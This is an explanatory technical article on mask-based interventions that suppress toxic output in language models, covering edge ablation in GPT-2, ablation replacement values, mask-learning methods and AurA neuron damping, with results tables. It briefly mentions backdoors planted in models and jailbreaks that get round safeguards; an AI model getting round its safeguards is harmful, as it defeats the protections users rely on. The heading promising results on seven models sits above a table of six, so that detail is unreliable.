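# Mask-based interventions for suppressing harmful outputs in language models

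## How masks on a language model work

A mask-based intervention changes what a language model produces by weakening or switching off selected parts of the model. The mask is a set of numbers, one for each part it can act on. A 1 leaves the part unchanged, a 0 switches it off, and a value in between weakens it. To make a model produce less toxic text, researchers choose these numbers using labelled examples of the harmful behaviour and of behaviour the model should keep. The technique draws on pruning, which removes parts of a neural network to make it smaller, and on interpretability research, where switching a part off is a standard way to find out what it does.

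### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Once "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77 of coming next. Actual models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

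The probabilities depend on the model's parameters. Most of these are weights, which are numbers that multiply other numbers inside the network. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that, across an enormous body of text, the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Some of that text is abusive, so a model does better in training if it predicts abuse well. Li, Davies and Nadeau point out in *Circuit Breaking* (2023) that a behaviour that helps a model during training can be unwanted afterwards.

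The usual measure of prediction is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.82 for "all", which had a probability of 0.44, and 2.53 for "that", which had a probability of 0.08. The loss on a longer text is the average over its tokens, and a higher loss means that the model is less likely to produce that text. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity, another way to express loss, as the exponential of the average loss. For the two words "all the", with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77, the average loss is 0.54 and the perplexity is 1.72. A rise of 0.1 in average loss raises perplexity by about 10.5 per cent, which helps in comparing a study that reports loss with one that reports perplexity.

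### The components

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the list. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions, where h is the stream as it enters the layer:

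h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Masks are practical because the stream is a sum, so a mask can remove one term without changing the components that compute the others. The effects are harder to predict because every later term depends on the altered sum.

Attention moves information between positions. Several attention heads work in parallel, each computing how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and copying over a weighted blend of information. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. A head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP combines them into a representation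 of the bridge itself.

The MLP usually contains thousands of neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes each neuron as having one set of weights that determines how strongly it activates and another set that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Some models replace the MLP with a set of parallel networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token.

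The components that a mask can act on include heads, neurons, experts, single weights and connections. To mask a connection, researchers can represent the model as a computational graph, in which nodes compute and edges carry one node's output to another. Masking an edge can stop a head's output from reaching one later component while it still reaches the others. The choice of component matters because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a property that Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity. Switching off a neuron that is active on insults may therefore impair abilities unrelated to insults. Li and colleagues gave this as a reason for masking edges instead of nodes.

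### Switching a component off

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that does not depend on the current text. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over some reference text. For a partial mask, Li and colleagues blend the real output with the replacement. If v is the component's value, m its replacement and w its mask value, the next component receives

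w·v + (1 − w)·m

Suppose a component outputs two numbers, which are (4, −2) on the current text and (3, 0) on average. With mean ablation and w = 0.25, the first number becomes 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25 and the second 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 0 = −0.5. With zero ablation and the same w, the result is (1, −0.5). At w = 0, mean ablation gives (3, 0) and zero ablation gives (0, 0).

Switching a component off by setting its output to zero (zero ablation) can disrupt the later layers, even though zero seems the natural meaning of "off". If the first number in this example always stays close to 3, training has fitted the later layers to values of about that size, so a zero is an extreme input that can push those layers into states they never reached in training. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was so disruptive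 that the researchers had to leave more components switched on to keep good performance.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the damage from replacing a component's output into deletion, the loss of information the component carried about the text, and spoofing, in which the replacement value makes later components compute as if the text were a different one, or unlike any text in training. To tell the two apart, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested the small model GPT-2, which had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1 per cent of the extra loss that zero caused, and 33.0 per cent of what the average caused. All three replacements delete the same information, so the differences between them come from spoofing,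 which therefore accounts for most of the damage from zeroing a typical component on this task.

Mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average, is milder than setting the output to zero, but it also removes less. It deletes only the part of the output that varies from text to text, so a component that constantly pushes towards coarse language would continue to do so. The average may also be a value the component never produces. For example, a component that outputs either 5 or −5 may average 0.

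Spoofing makes a drop in toxic output hard to interpret. The mask may have disabled the components responsible for that output, or it may have introduced an abnormal value that disrupted the model more generally. Only tests on other behaviour can distinguish between these explanations.

### Choosing the mask

In most methods, researchers assemble a harm set, with examples of the behaviour they want to suppress, and a retain set, with examples of behaviour the model must keep. They apply a rule to these examples to produce a mask. They then test the masked model on text they did not use to make the mask, measuring efficacy (how much the target behaviour decreases) and specificity (how little other behaviour changes).

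The retain set is weaker than the harm set. Li and colleagues define successful removal as high loss on the target behaviour with no added loss on any behaviour wholly distinct from it. No sample can cover all of those distinct behaviours, so ordinary web text often has to represent them. But web text contains some abuse, so training on the retain set can reward the same behaviour that training on the harm set penalises.

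One way to choose components is gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains the model. The weights stay frozen and only the mask values change. In the version that Li and colleagues use, every value starts at 1, and the program looks for a mask that minimises

(loss on retain set) − α·(loss on harm set) + λ·(penalty for ablations)

Here α sets the weight given to suppression, and λ penalises cuts so that the search makes few of them. At the end, a threshold rounds each mask value to 0 or 1. One argument for masks is that they are less prone to overfitting than fine-tuning, because a model with millions of adjustable weights can memorise a small harm set. This argument is good for masks over heads or edges, but much weaker for masks over single weights, where there may be as many mask values as weights.

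Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, show how selective a learned mask can be. They searched for the heads and neurons behind a single fact in a single question format, using an objective that penalised changes to other facts or other formats. For facts about official languages in the model OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the selected components cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent, measured on phrasings held out from the search. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 per cent. This selectivity may not carry over to toxicity, which lacks the clear right answers that facts have.

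Other researchers score each component, rank the scores and ablate the highest-ranked components. The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers several kinds of score. One that takes little compute compares a neuron's average activation on two sets of text. This gives only a correlation, because a neuron can be highly active while a later layer cancels its effect. Ablating each component by itself and recording the change in output gives causal evidence, but requires a separate run for every component. A gradient calculation approximates all those changes at once, but it assumes that the output responds linearly, which can fail for a change as large as switching a component off. Ranking can still work well. In one experiment in the survey, researchers found neurons that activated selectively on Chinese, and when they set those neurons to zero, the model answered in English.

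A ranking usually scores components one at a time, so it can miss two that do the same job, because ablating either alone changes little. A learned mask can find such combinations, but it can also find any other combination that lowers the objective, including unhelpful ones.

Researchers can also fix the mask before training. They choose which weights should hold the unwanted behaviour and mask the training updates accordingly, so they know which weights to switch off later.

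A mask on a finished model only removes or weakens what is already there. Among the main alternatives, fine-tuning continues training and can change any weight, while a steering vector adds a chosen direction to the model's activations to push the output towards or away from some quality. An output filter blocks text after the model has generated it and leaves the model unchanged.

### Scoring the output

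Higher loss on a collection of toxic comments means the model is less likely to produce those comments, but it does not show what the model will write instead. Researchers therefore also let the model continue a set of prompts and score the continuations with a toxicity classifier, a separate model that returns a number between 0 and 1. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

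*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Perspective score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, on the assumption that half of all text is toxic. It does not measure severity or agreement among annotators. Each study picks its own threshold for "toxic", often without reporting it. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 per cent. A difference between two papers from different years may therefore be partly due to changes in the classifier. Nobody will be able to check this after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

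Hartmann and colleagues also object to using the same tool to label data and to grade the resulting models. If a classifier marks harmless text as toxic, for instance because of its dialect, a mask that suppresses such text will score as a success.

### What the labels pick out, and what remains

A fall in toxicity scores is hard to interpret without knowing what the labels picked out. A rule for choosing components uses only the difference between two sets of text, so anything that correlates with the harm label can enter the mask. In *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) deliberately built a sample of tweets in which toxicity correlated with the author's race. Toxic tweets by Black authors made up 42.5 per cent of the sample and toxic tweets by white authors only 7.5 per cent, with the proportions reversed for non-toxic tweets.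 They then measured how much information about race leaked into the representations that BERT, an earlier transformer, used to detect toxicity. Fine-tuning gave a leakage score of 93.0, while masks over frozen weights gave 59.8 with the same performance on toxicity. However, the researchers had supplied race as a second label, and a harm set labelled only for toxicity lacks that information for separating insults from dialect.

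A mask may make a behaviour less likely without removing it. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, because models often have redundant pathways. The components researchers identify for a behaviour typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of its variation, and when one is removed, others may compensate. In the experiment by Elhelo and colleagues, a fact that had become hard to retrieve in one question format was still available in the others. Similarly, a model that no longer produces insults after one kind of prompt may still produce them after another. Researchers can test for removal more reliably by using varied prompts and many samples, and by training the model further. If a little further training brings the behaviour back, which researchers call relearning, the mask had left much of the underlying ability in place.

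## Cutting 12 of 11,611 edges in GPT-2

Li and colleagues introduced the use of a learned mask to make a language model less toxic in a short paper at a 2023 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Earlier work had used masks over neurons to disable backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. Li and colleagues instead cut connections, or edges, to suppress a behaviour that GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) had learned from ordinary training text. They called the method targeted edge ablation. The 2024 "circuit breakers" method, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, is a different technique that retrains a model's internal representations and learns no mask over edges.

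### What would count as removal

Li and colleagues treat a behaviour as a probability distribution D over texts on which the model M has a loss below some threshold K. Removing the behaviour means producing a new model M* for which

L(M*, D) > K

L(M*, D′) ≤ L(M, D′) for every behaviour D′ disjoint from D

Here L is the loss. Two behaviours are disjoint if no text has positive probability under both. The upper line expresses efficacy, and the lower line expresses specificity.

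The specificity condition forbids any rise in loss, however small, on any behaviour disjoint from D, and hardly any edit to a real model could satisfy this. But the condition does not protect behaviours that overlap with D. If D includes some texts that quote abuse to report or condemn it, a model that can no longer write such reports may still satisfy the definition.

### The model as a graph

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. With the input and the output, that makes 144 + 12 + 2 = 158 nodes. Every component reads the residual stream, which is the sum of the earlier outputs, so each of those outputs can count as a separate input with its own edge. A head in layer 8, for example, has 92 incoming edges: one from the token embeddings, 84 from the heads in the seven layers below, and 7 from their MLPs.

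The 158 nodes form 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403 pairs. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot receive one another's output. This rules out 66 pairs per layer, or 792 in all, and leaves 11,611 edges. To cut the edge from a head in layer 3 to a head in layer 8, the program replaces the layer-3 head's term in the sum that forms the layer-8 head's input.

Researchers choose how detailed to make the graph. They could split each head into the parts that compute queries, keys and values, as Li and colleagues suggest for more precise cuts. At the extreme, they could make every multiplication a node. A finer graph has more edges that can be masked, and so more ways to fit the examples.

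Most research on computational graphs looks for a circuit, a small set of edges that is sufficient for a behaviour when everything else is ablated. Li and colleagues instead looked for edges that are necessary for it. The two searches can find quite different edges, because a behaviour with several parallel routes from input to output survives unless every route is cut.

### The objective and a puzzle in its penalty

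The search uses the objective given earlier, in which α weights the harm set and λ weights the penalty for cuts. Li and colleagues increased λ during training. They found that this made the search first find a set of cuts that removes the behaviour, then shrink that set.

For GPT-2, the paper gives the penalty as the sum of the mask values, Σw, weighted by λ(t) = (t − 20)/10,000, where t is training time. This looks like a mistake, because the stated aim is to make few cuts, and this penalty would encourage more. The sum is highest, at 11,611, when the model is intact, and falls with each cut. By t = 120, λ would be 0.01, so cutting 1,000 edges would lower the objective by 10, more than twice the model's loss on web text. A search that used this penalty would be unlikely to stop at 12 cuts.

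An appendix to the same paper, on handwritten digits, uses a penalty that does fit the aim, Σ√(1 − w), which is zero for an intact model and rises with every cut. Elhelo and colleagues likewise penalise 1 minus the mask value in their masks over heads and neurons. If the GPT-2 penalty was meant to be Σ(1 − w), the odd schedule also makes sense. λ is negative until t = 20, so the penalty term would reward cuts at first and penalise them afterwards, which is the sequence that Li and colleagues describe. A misprint is the most likely explanation, and anyone repeating the experiment from the formula alone should know about it.

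The square root in the digits penalty favours cutting edges fully or leaving them intact. Two half-cut edges add 2 × √0.5 = 1.41 to the penalty, while one fully cut edge and one intact edge add 1. A linear penalty adds 1 in both cases, so it can leave many edges partly cut, and the final rounding then produces a different mask from the one the search optimised.

### The data and the results

Li and colleagues drew the harm set from Politically Incorrect, a 4chan board. They took excerpts from posts that Perspective API scored above 0.9 for toxicity, so any errors in that classifier carried over into the labels. They call the harm set small but don't give its size. For the retain set, they used 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as a stand-in for GPT-2's training data.

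The experiment compared two learned masks with three methods that edit the model's weights. The first mask used zero ablation with α = 0.2 and cut 12 edges, about 0.1 per cent of the total. The second used mean ablation with α = 0.15 and cut 84. Among the weight-editing methods, joint fine-tuning used the same two loss terms as the masks, with α = 0.2, and stopped early to limit overfitting. Gradient ascent trained the model only to raise its loss on the harm set. Task arithmetic fine-tuned a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model.

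All measurements use text held out from training. Detoxify, a different toxicity classifier from the one that produced the labels, scored each model's continuations of toxic prompts.

| Model | Toxicity of continuations | Toxicity of continuations (original above 0.9) | Loss on toxic text | Loss on toxic text (original below 5) | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
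| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.435 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.486 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.470 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 13.020 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.827 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.339 | 20.980 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

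Cutting 12 edges lowered the average toxicity score by 28 per cent, and by 40 per cent on the prompts that had drawn the most toxic continuations from the original model. With 84 edges, the reductions were 38 and 53 per cent. After 12 cuts, loss on web text rose by only 0.016, a 1.6 per cent increase in perplexity. If the cuts had worked by disrupting the model generally, the last two columns should have shown it, and they did not. The 12-edge result is striking for a change to one edge in a thousand, though a good deal of toxicity remained.

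But the loss on the toxic text barely changed. It rose by 0.073 after 12 cuts, so the model gave each token of the toxic posts a probability only about 7 per cent lower than before. After 84 cuts the loss fell below the original model's, so the edited model was slightly more likely to produce those posts word for word. Neither mask removed the behaviour by the paper's own definition. Li and colleagues set no K for GPT-2, but they treat a loss below 5 as low when they select test texts, and both masked models stayed near 4.5 on those texts. Only gradient ascent and joint fine-tuning raised the loss well above 5.

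A model can write less toxic text yet predict toxic text as well as before, possibly because loss is an average over all tokens and most words in an abusive post are ordinary. Suppose one token in 50 is a slur, and a mask makes slurs 38 times less likely while changing nothing else. The loss on each slur rises by about 3.65, but the average rises by only 0.073. The mask may also have changed what the model tends to write after a toxic prompt without much changing how well it predicts toxic text written by someone else. The results in the table don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, average loss is a poor measure of this behaviour, and a definition based on it may set the wrong goal, since a model with a very high loss on whole 4chan posts has lost the ability to predict their grammar and punctuation as well as their insults.

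### How strong were the baselines?

In the table, task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text by 0.403 and the 12-edge mask raised it by 0.073, and the gap is similar on the selected texts. The mask did better on the other four measures. These results contradict Li and colleagues' claim that the mask beats task arithmetic on every measure of efficacy and specificity.

Task arithmetic also performed much better in the paper that introduced it. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), subtracting a toxic weight change from GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic generations from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent and kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 points of the original. In the 4chan experiment, the same technique lowered the average toxicity score only from 0.453 to 0.351. These results do not conflict, because the studies differ in model size, training data and scoring, and toxic prompts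 are a harder test. They do suggest that more careful tuning might have made task arithmetic more competitive in the 4chan experiment. In both studies, gradient ascent ended toxic output in GPT-2 by ruining the model's language in general.

Joint fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic continuations, with an average toxicity score of 0.009, and its loss on ordinary web text was slightly better than the original model's. The harm appeared only when toxic text came before the web text. Loss then rose from 4.617 to 7.402, which multiplies perplexity by about 16, whereas the 12-edge mask raised it only to 4.623. In effect, the fine-tuned model wrote badly whenever the context was offensive. This would affect a user who pastes in an abusive message and asks for help with a reply, and a test on clean text alone would have missed it.

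Still, this compares a mild intervention with a drastic one, and shows each method at only one or two settings. Fine-tuning with a smaller α, or for fewer steps, might have reached the mask's toxicity score of 0.328 with little loss of coherence. Showing that masks offer a better tradeoff would require varying the strength of each method and comparing the damage at equal levels of toxicity.

### Why a limited mask might generalise better

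The paper's main theoretical argument for masks concerns cases where the harm set is small or incomplete. Examples of bad behaviour can be hard to collect. Li and colleagues mention jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The objective also still rewards low loss on any unlabelled abuse in the retain set.

Fine-tuning can easily satisfy both demands by making the model memorise the labelled examples and give a high loss to those alone, while it predicts all other toxic text as well as before. The objective would then score very well even though the behaviour had barely changed. A mask has much less room to do this because it can only weaken existing connections, so it has to rely on whatever specialisation the model developed during training. If toxic text in general depends on certain edges, cutting them will also affect unlabelled examples, regardless of what the retain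 set rewards.

There are about 2^133 ways to choose 12 edges from 11,611, so the finished mask holds about 133 bits of information. That is roughly 17 typed characters, too little to store a list of forum posts. This limit applies only to the rounded mask, but during the search, 11,611 values can vary continuously, and the limit depends on a penalty keeping the number of cuts low.

Limited expressivity protects against fitting individual examples, but much less against a misleading pattern that they all share, so the mask may still cut the wrong edges. If every labelled example comes from one forum, impairing the model's ability to reproduce that forum's style will satisfy the objective as well as impairing its ability to produce abuse, and will also affect the forum's harmless posts.

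The GPT-2 results give this argument only modest support. The masks reduced toxicity on new prompts, as the argument predicts. But it also predicts that fine-tuning will memorise the harm set and fail on new toxic text, whereas joint fine-tuning had far better efficacy on held-out text than the masks did. Its problem was that it also affected harmless text that followed toxic text. Early stopping may have prevented memorisation, and toxic examples were not scarce, since a classifier can pull as many as needed from a 4chan archive. The paper does not test the argument directly, which would mean shrinking the harm set step by step, or planting known toxic texts in the retain set, and checking which method fails sooner.

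The table better fits a second argument from the paper. Fine-tuning can reorganise a model's computation and build new behaviour, such as writing nonsense after an insult. Li and colleagues argue that ablation is unlikely to do this because it only reduces the information available to later components. That would explain why the masked models stayed coherent after toxic prompts. It is also a reason for researchers to prefer a mask if they want their earlier findings about how the model works internally to stay valid after the edit.

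#### Thirty handwritten digits

The paper's other experiment is closer to the small-data case. Li and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They then used 30 examples to try to remove its ability to recognise one digit, such as 3. Cutting everything that leads to the output for "3" would have been a trivial solution, so they merged the ten digits into five pairs that each shared an output neuron. The network had to keep recognising the other digit in the pair through that same neuron.

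Using thirty examples, the search cut 400 of about 38,000 edges. Accuracy on held-out 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21 per cent, where guessing would give 20. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99 to 97 per cent, which means about three times as many errors. Li and colleagues call the result a modest success.

The experiment is ambiguous evidence that limited expressivity helps a mask generalise. The mask has one weight for each of the 11,611 edges, so a small number of adjustable values cannot explain why it generalised. The penalty on cuts and the rule that a connection can only be weakened are more plausible explanations. The experiment also did not include a network fine-tuned on the same 30 examples, so it shows that a mask can work with little data, but not whether fine-tuning would have done worse.

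Later work examines whether a restricted edit lasts. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) combines a mask that protects general knowledge with another that keeps the intervention minimal. When the researchers dropped the minimal-intervention mask on Qwen2.5-3B, the edited model was safe at first, but its safety collapsed after retraining. A random mask did badly on every measure, so the choice of components also mattered. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, likewise found that an edit's robustness depends heavily on how researchers locate the components to change. Li and colleagues did not retrain their masked models or compare their 12 edges with 12 random ones.

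### Better ways to learn the mask

Since 2023, researchers have improved the search, mostly to find circuits. Their techniques also apply to suppression because both tasks involve using gradient descent to choose a few edges or heads from thousands.

A basic difficulty is that the search works with partial cuts while the finished mask contains only whole ones. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), narrows this gap by drawing mask values at random during training. For each edge, the program draws a number s between 0 and 1 from a distribution that training can shift towards either end, and computes

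z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The mask value is exactly 0 when s is below about 0.083 and exactly 1 when s is above about 0.917. The model therefore trains much of the time with edges fully cut or fully intact, so the final rounding changes it less.

Edge Pruning also replaces the hand-tuned penalty with a target for the share of edges to remove. The target rises during training, and the program adjusts the penalty's strength to keep the mask close to the target. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of masks, which switch off whole nodes, after finding that it was hard to remove enough edges with edge masks alone.

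Edge Pruning was compared on GPT-2 Small with ACDC, a search that tests one edge at a time, and with a fast method that estimates every edge's effect from gradients. The task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. With 200 examples, all three methods kept about 3.4 per cent of the edges. The divergence from the full model's predictions was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for the gradient estimate. The gradient estimate took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning took only 51 minutes and its divergence fell to 0.20. Being able to use that many examples matters for toxicity, which is varied enough that a few hundred may not specify it.

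The method also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of 1,041 edges that solved logic problems with 79.25 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. The search needed 32 high-end graphics processors, partly because the program has to store every component's output separately to mask the edges between them. The result concerns which edges suffice for a task, and Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit that reproduces the model's output perfectly can misrepresent the computations the full model needs, so its edges are not automatically the right ones to cut.

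Li and Janson addressed the same problem with a different method, which they call uniform gradient sampling. Suppose that weakening an edge to a mask value w adds (1 − w)² to the loss. At w = 1, where the search starts, the slope is zero, so the edge appears to have no effect, although cutting it fully would add 1. If the program instead picks w uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and averages the slopes, it gets −1, which correctly implies that the loss rises by 1 as w falls from 1 to 0. This works for any smooth curve, because the total change between two points is the average slope times the distance.

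The program samples partial values most often for edges that are still undecided, and usually sets the others to 0 or 1. Li and Janson do this for many edges at once, assuming that the edges do not distort one another's estimates much. On the sentence task above, they found a circuit of 385 edges, 52 per cent fewer than in the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss.

Straight-through training removes the gap between partial and whole cuts altogether. The program keeps a continuous score s for every component, but always runs the model with a binary mask. In the version by Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, the mask value is

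m = hard(s) + s − stopgrad(s)

Here hard(s) is 1 for the k components with the highest scores and 0 for the rest, and stopgrad leaves a number unchanged but makes gradient descent treat it as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the model runs with exactly k components selected. The gradient still passes through the middle term and adjusts the scores as if the mask were continuous. This gradient is only an approximation, but the method lets researchers fix the mask's size in advance and avoid rounding at the end. Elhelo and colleagues also use a straight-through mask, but with a cut-off of 0.5 instead of a fixed k.

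Zou and colleagues studied which attention heads affect whether a model reports an artificial change to its own activations. Their method for choosing k, the number of heads in a mask, would also suit work on toxicity. They trained masks of up to 64 heads and compared each with ten random sets of the same size from the same layers. In all three models they tested, the learned masks became clearly more effective than the random ones between 16 and 32 heads, so they chose 32, or 2.8 to 4.2 per cent of the heads. Without such a control, a reader cannot tell whether an effect comes from the particular components or from disturbing that many of them.

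### Better replacement values

The 2023 masks replaced the value carried by each edge they cut with either zero or an average. The mask that used zero cut 12 edges, and the one that used an average cut 84. Their values of α also differed, which may explain part of the gap. But zero is the more disruptive replacement, and a search that uses it may need fewer cuts for that reason alone.

Edge Pruning replaces the value of each masked edge with the value it would have had on a corrupted version of the prompt, which the researchers write by changing one crucial detail, such as a name. This keeps the values realistic, but every example needs a matching pair of texts. Li and Janson point out that such pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. Toxicity seems to be one of these, since there is often no neutral sentence that matches an insult word for word. A deployed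 model would also need a harmless counterpart for each prompt a user typed.

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in the experiment on deletion and spoofing described earlier, avoids this by using one constant for all texts. If A is the component and a the constant, they choose

a* = the value of a that minimises the expected loss of the model with A set to a

This loss is measured against the original model's predictions. No replacement that ignores the current text can have a lower average loss than the optimal constant, a*. Drawing replacements at random, for example, gives the average of the losses for the constants drawn, which cannot be lower than the lowest of those losses. There is no formula for a*, so the program starts from the component's mean output and improves it by gradient descent. In circuits of 1,000 edges for the sentence task, the loss with optimal constants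 was 62 per cent lower than with means and 32 per cent lower than with values from corrupted texts.

The best constant for one component may depend on which other components are cut. Li and Janson therefore learn the constants and the mask together, with a single constant for all the edges that leave a node. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a procedure that needs less computation. It computes a constant for each component beforehand, in at most 1,000 training steps, and keeps the constants fixed during the circuit search.

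Researchers using optimal ablation against toxic output would have to choose which texts to fit the constants to, a choice that does not arise for circuits. Constants fitted to the harm set would preserve the model's predictions on toxic text as well as any constant can, which defeats the purpose. Fitting them to the retain set seems more sensible. The cuts would then do as little damage as possible to ordinary text, and a fall in toxicity would be more likely to result from missing information than from a strange replacement value. Researchers could also fit the constants to raise the loss on the harm set, but the replacements would then work like steering vectors along the cut edges. Each constant in GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers, so a mask with 12 cuts could gain as many as 9,216 adjustable values, which would restore much of the freedom to overfit that the mask was supposed to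 remove.

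## Damping neurons that respond to toxic text

Scoring neurons is simpler than searching for edges by gradient descent. Researchers measure how well each neuron's activation separates toxic from non-toxic text, then weaken the neurons that separate it best. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues introduced the main method of this kind, AurA, in *Whispering Experts* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They tested it on models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2 Small. AurA requires no training and has no settings to tune.

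### Scoring a neuron as a detector

The harm set consists of 500 toxic comments, with 2,000 non-toxic comments for contrast. Both come from a 2018 Jigsaw collection of Wikipedia comments, so any bias in Jigsaw's labels affects the scores. For each comment, the program records the neuron's highest pre-activation value across all tokens.

The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that the neuron has a higher value on a randomly chosen toxic comment than on a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Suppose a neuron's values are 3.1 and 1.0 on two toxic comments, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.0 on five non-toxic ones. The toxic comment has the higher value in eight of the ten pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. A perfect detector scores 1, and a neuron whose values are unrelated to toxicity scores about 0.5, however many comments of each kind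 there are.

AurA leaves neurons at or below 0.5 unchanged. It multiplies the value of every other neuron by

1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) = 2(1 − AUROC)

The neuron in the example gets a factor of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.52 gets 0.96, so it hardly changes, and a perfect detector gets 0. In the models that Suau and colleagues tested, the strongest detectors had factors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. These factors serve as the mask values. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by the factor makes the change permanent, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

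Taking a neuron's highest value over all tokens gives longer comments more chances to produce a high value, so if toxic and non-toxic comments differ in length, the AUROC partly measures length. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) found in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* that averaging over tokens was more robust in a related method.

### Zeroing, constant damping and proportional damping

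Suau and colleagues compared AurA with two simpler rules. One sets the *k* neurons with the highest scores to zero, and the other multiplies them all by the same constant. They measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings. The model wrote 25 short continuations for each of 5,000 prompts. The toxicity score is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which can be higher than the share of all continuations that are toxic.

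On MPT-7B, which has about 655,000 candidate neurons, the original toxicity score was 0.333 and the perplexity on Wikipedia text was 5.98. Zeroing the best number of neurons lowered toxicity only by a factor of 1.1, with a perplexity of 6.04. Zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons raised both toxicity and perplexity. Constant damping with a factor of 0.5 and the best *k* lowered toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity to 6.90. AurA's proportional damping lowered toxicity less, by a factor of 1.8, but it raised perplexity only to 6.32 and did not require a search over two settings for every model.

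AurA can safely include every neuron above 0.5 because it damps each one in proportion to how well it detects toxic text. Most of those neurons are barely better than chance, so AurA damps them only slightly. When Suau and colleagues zeroed the whole set, or damped it by a constant, perplexity rose above 1,000.

As a control, the researchers applied constant damping to random sets of neurons in MPT-7B, in five runs. Perplexity rose but toxicity hardly changed, so general disruption does not explain why toxicity fell when they damped the neurons that respond to toxic text.

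### Results on seven models

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, zeroing | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, zeroing | Perplexity, AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
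| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
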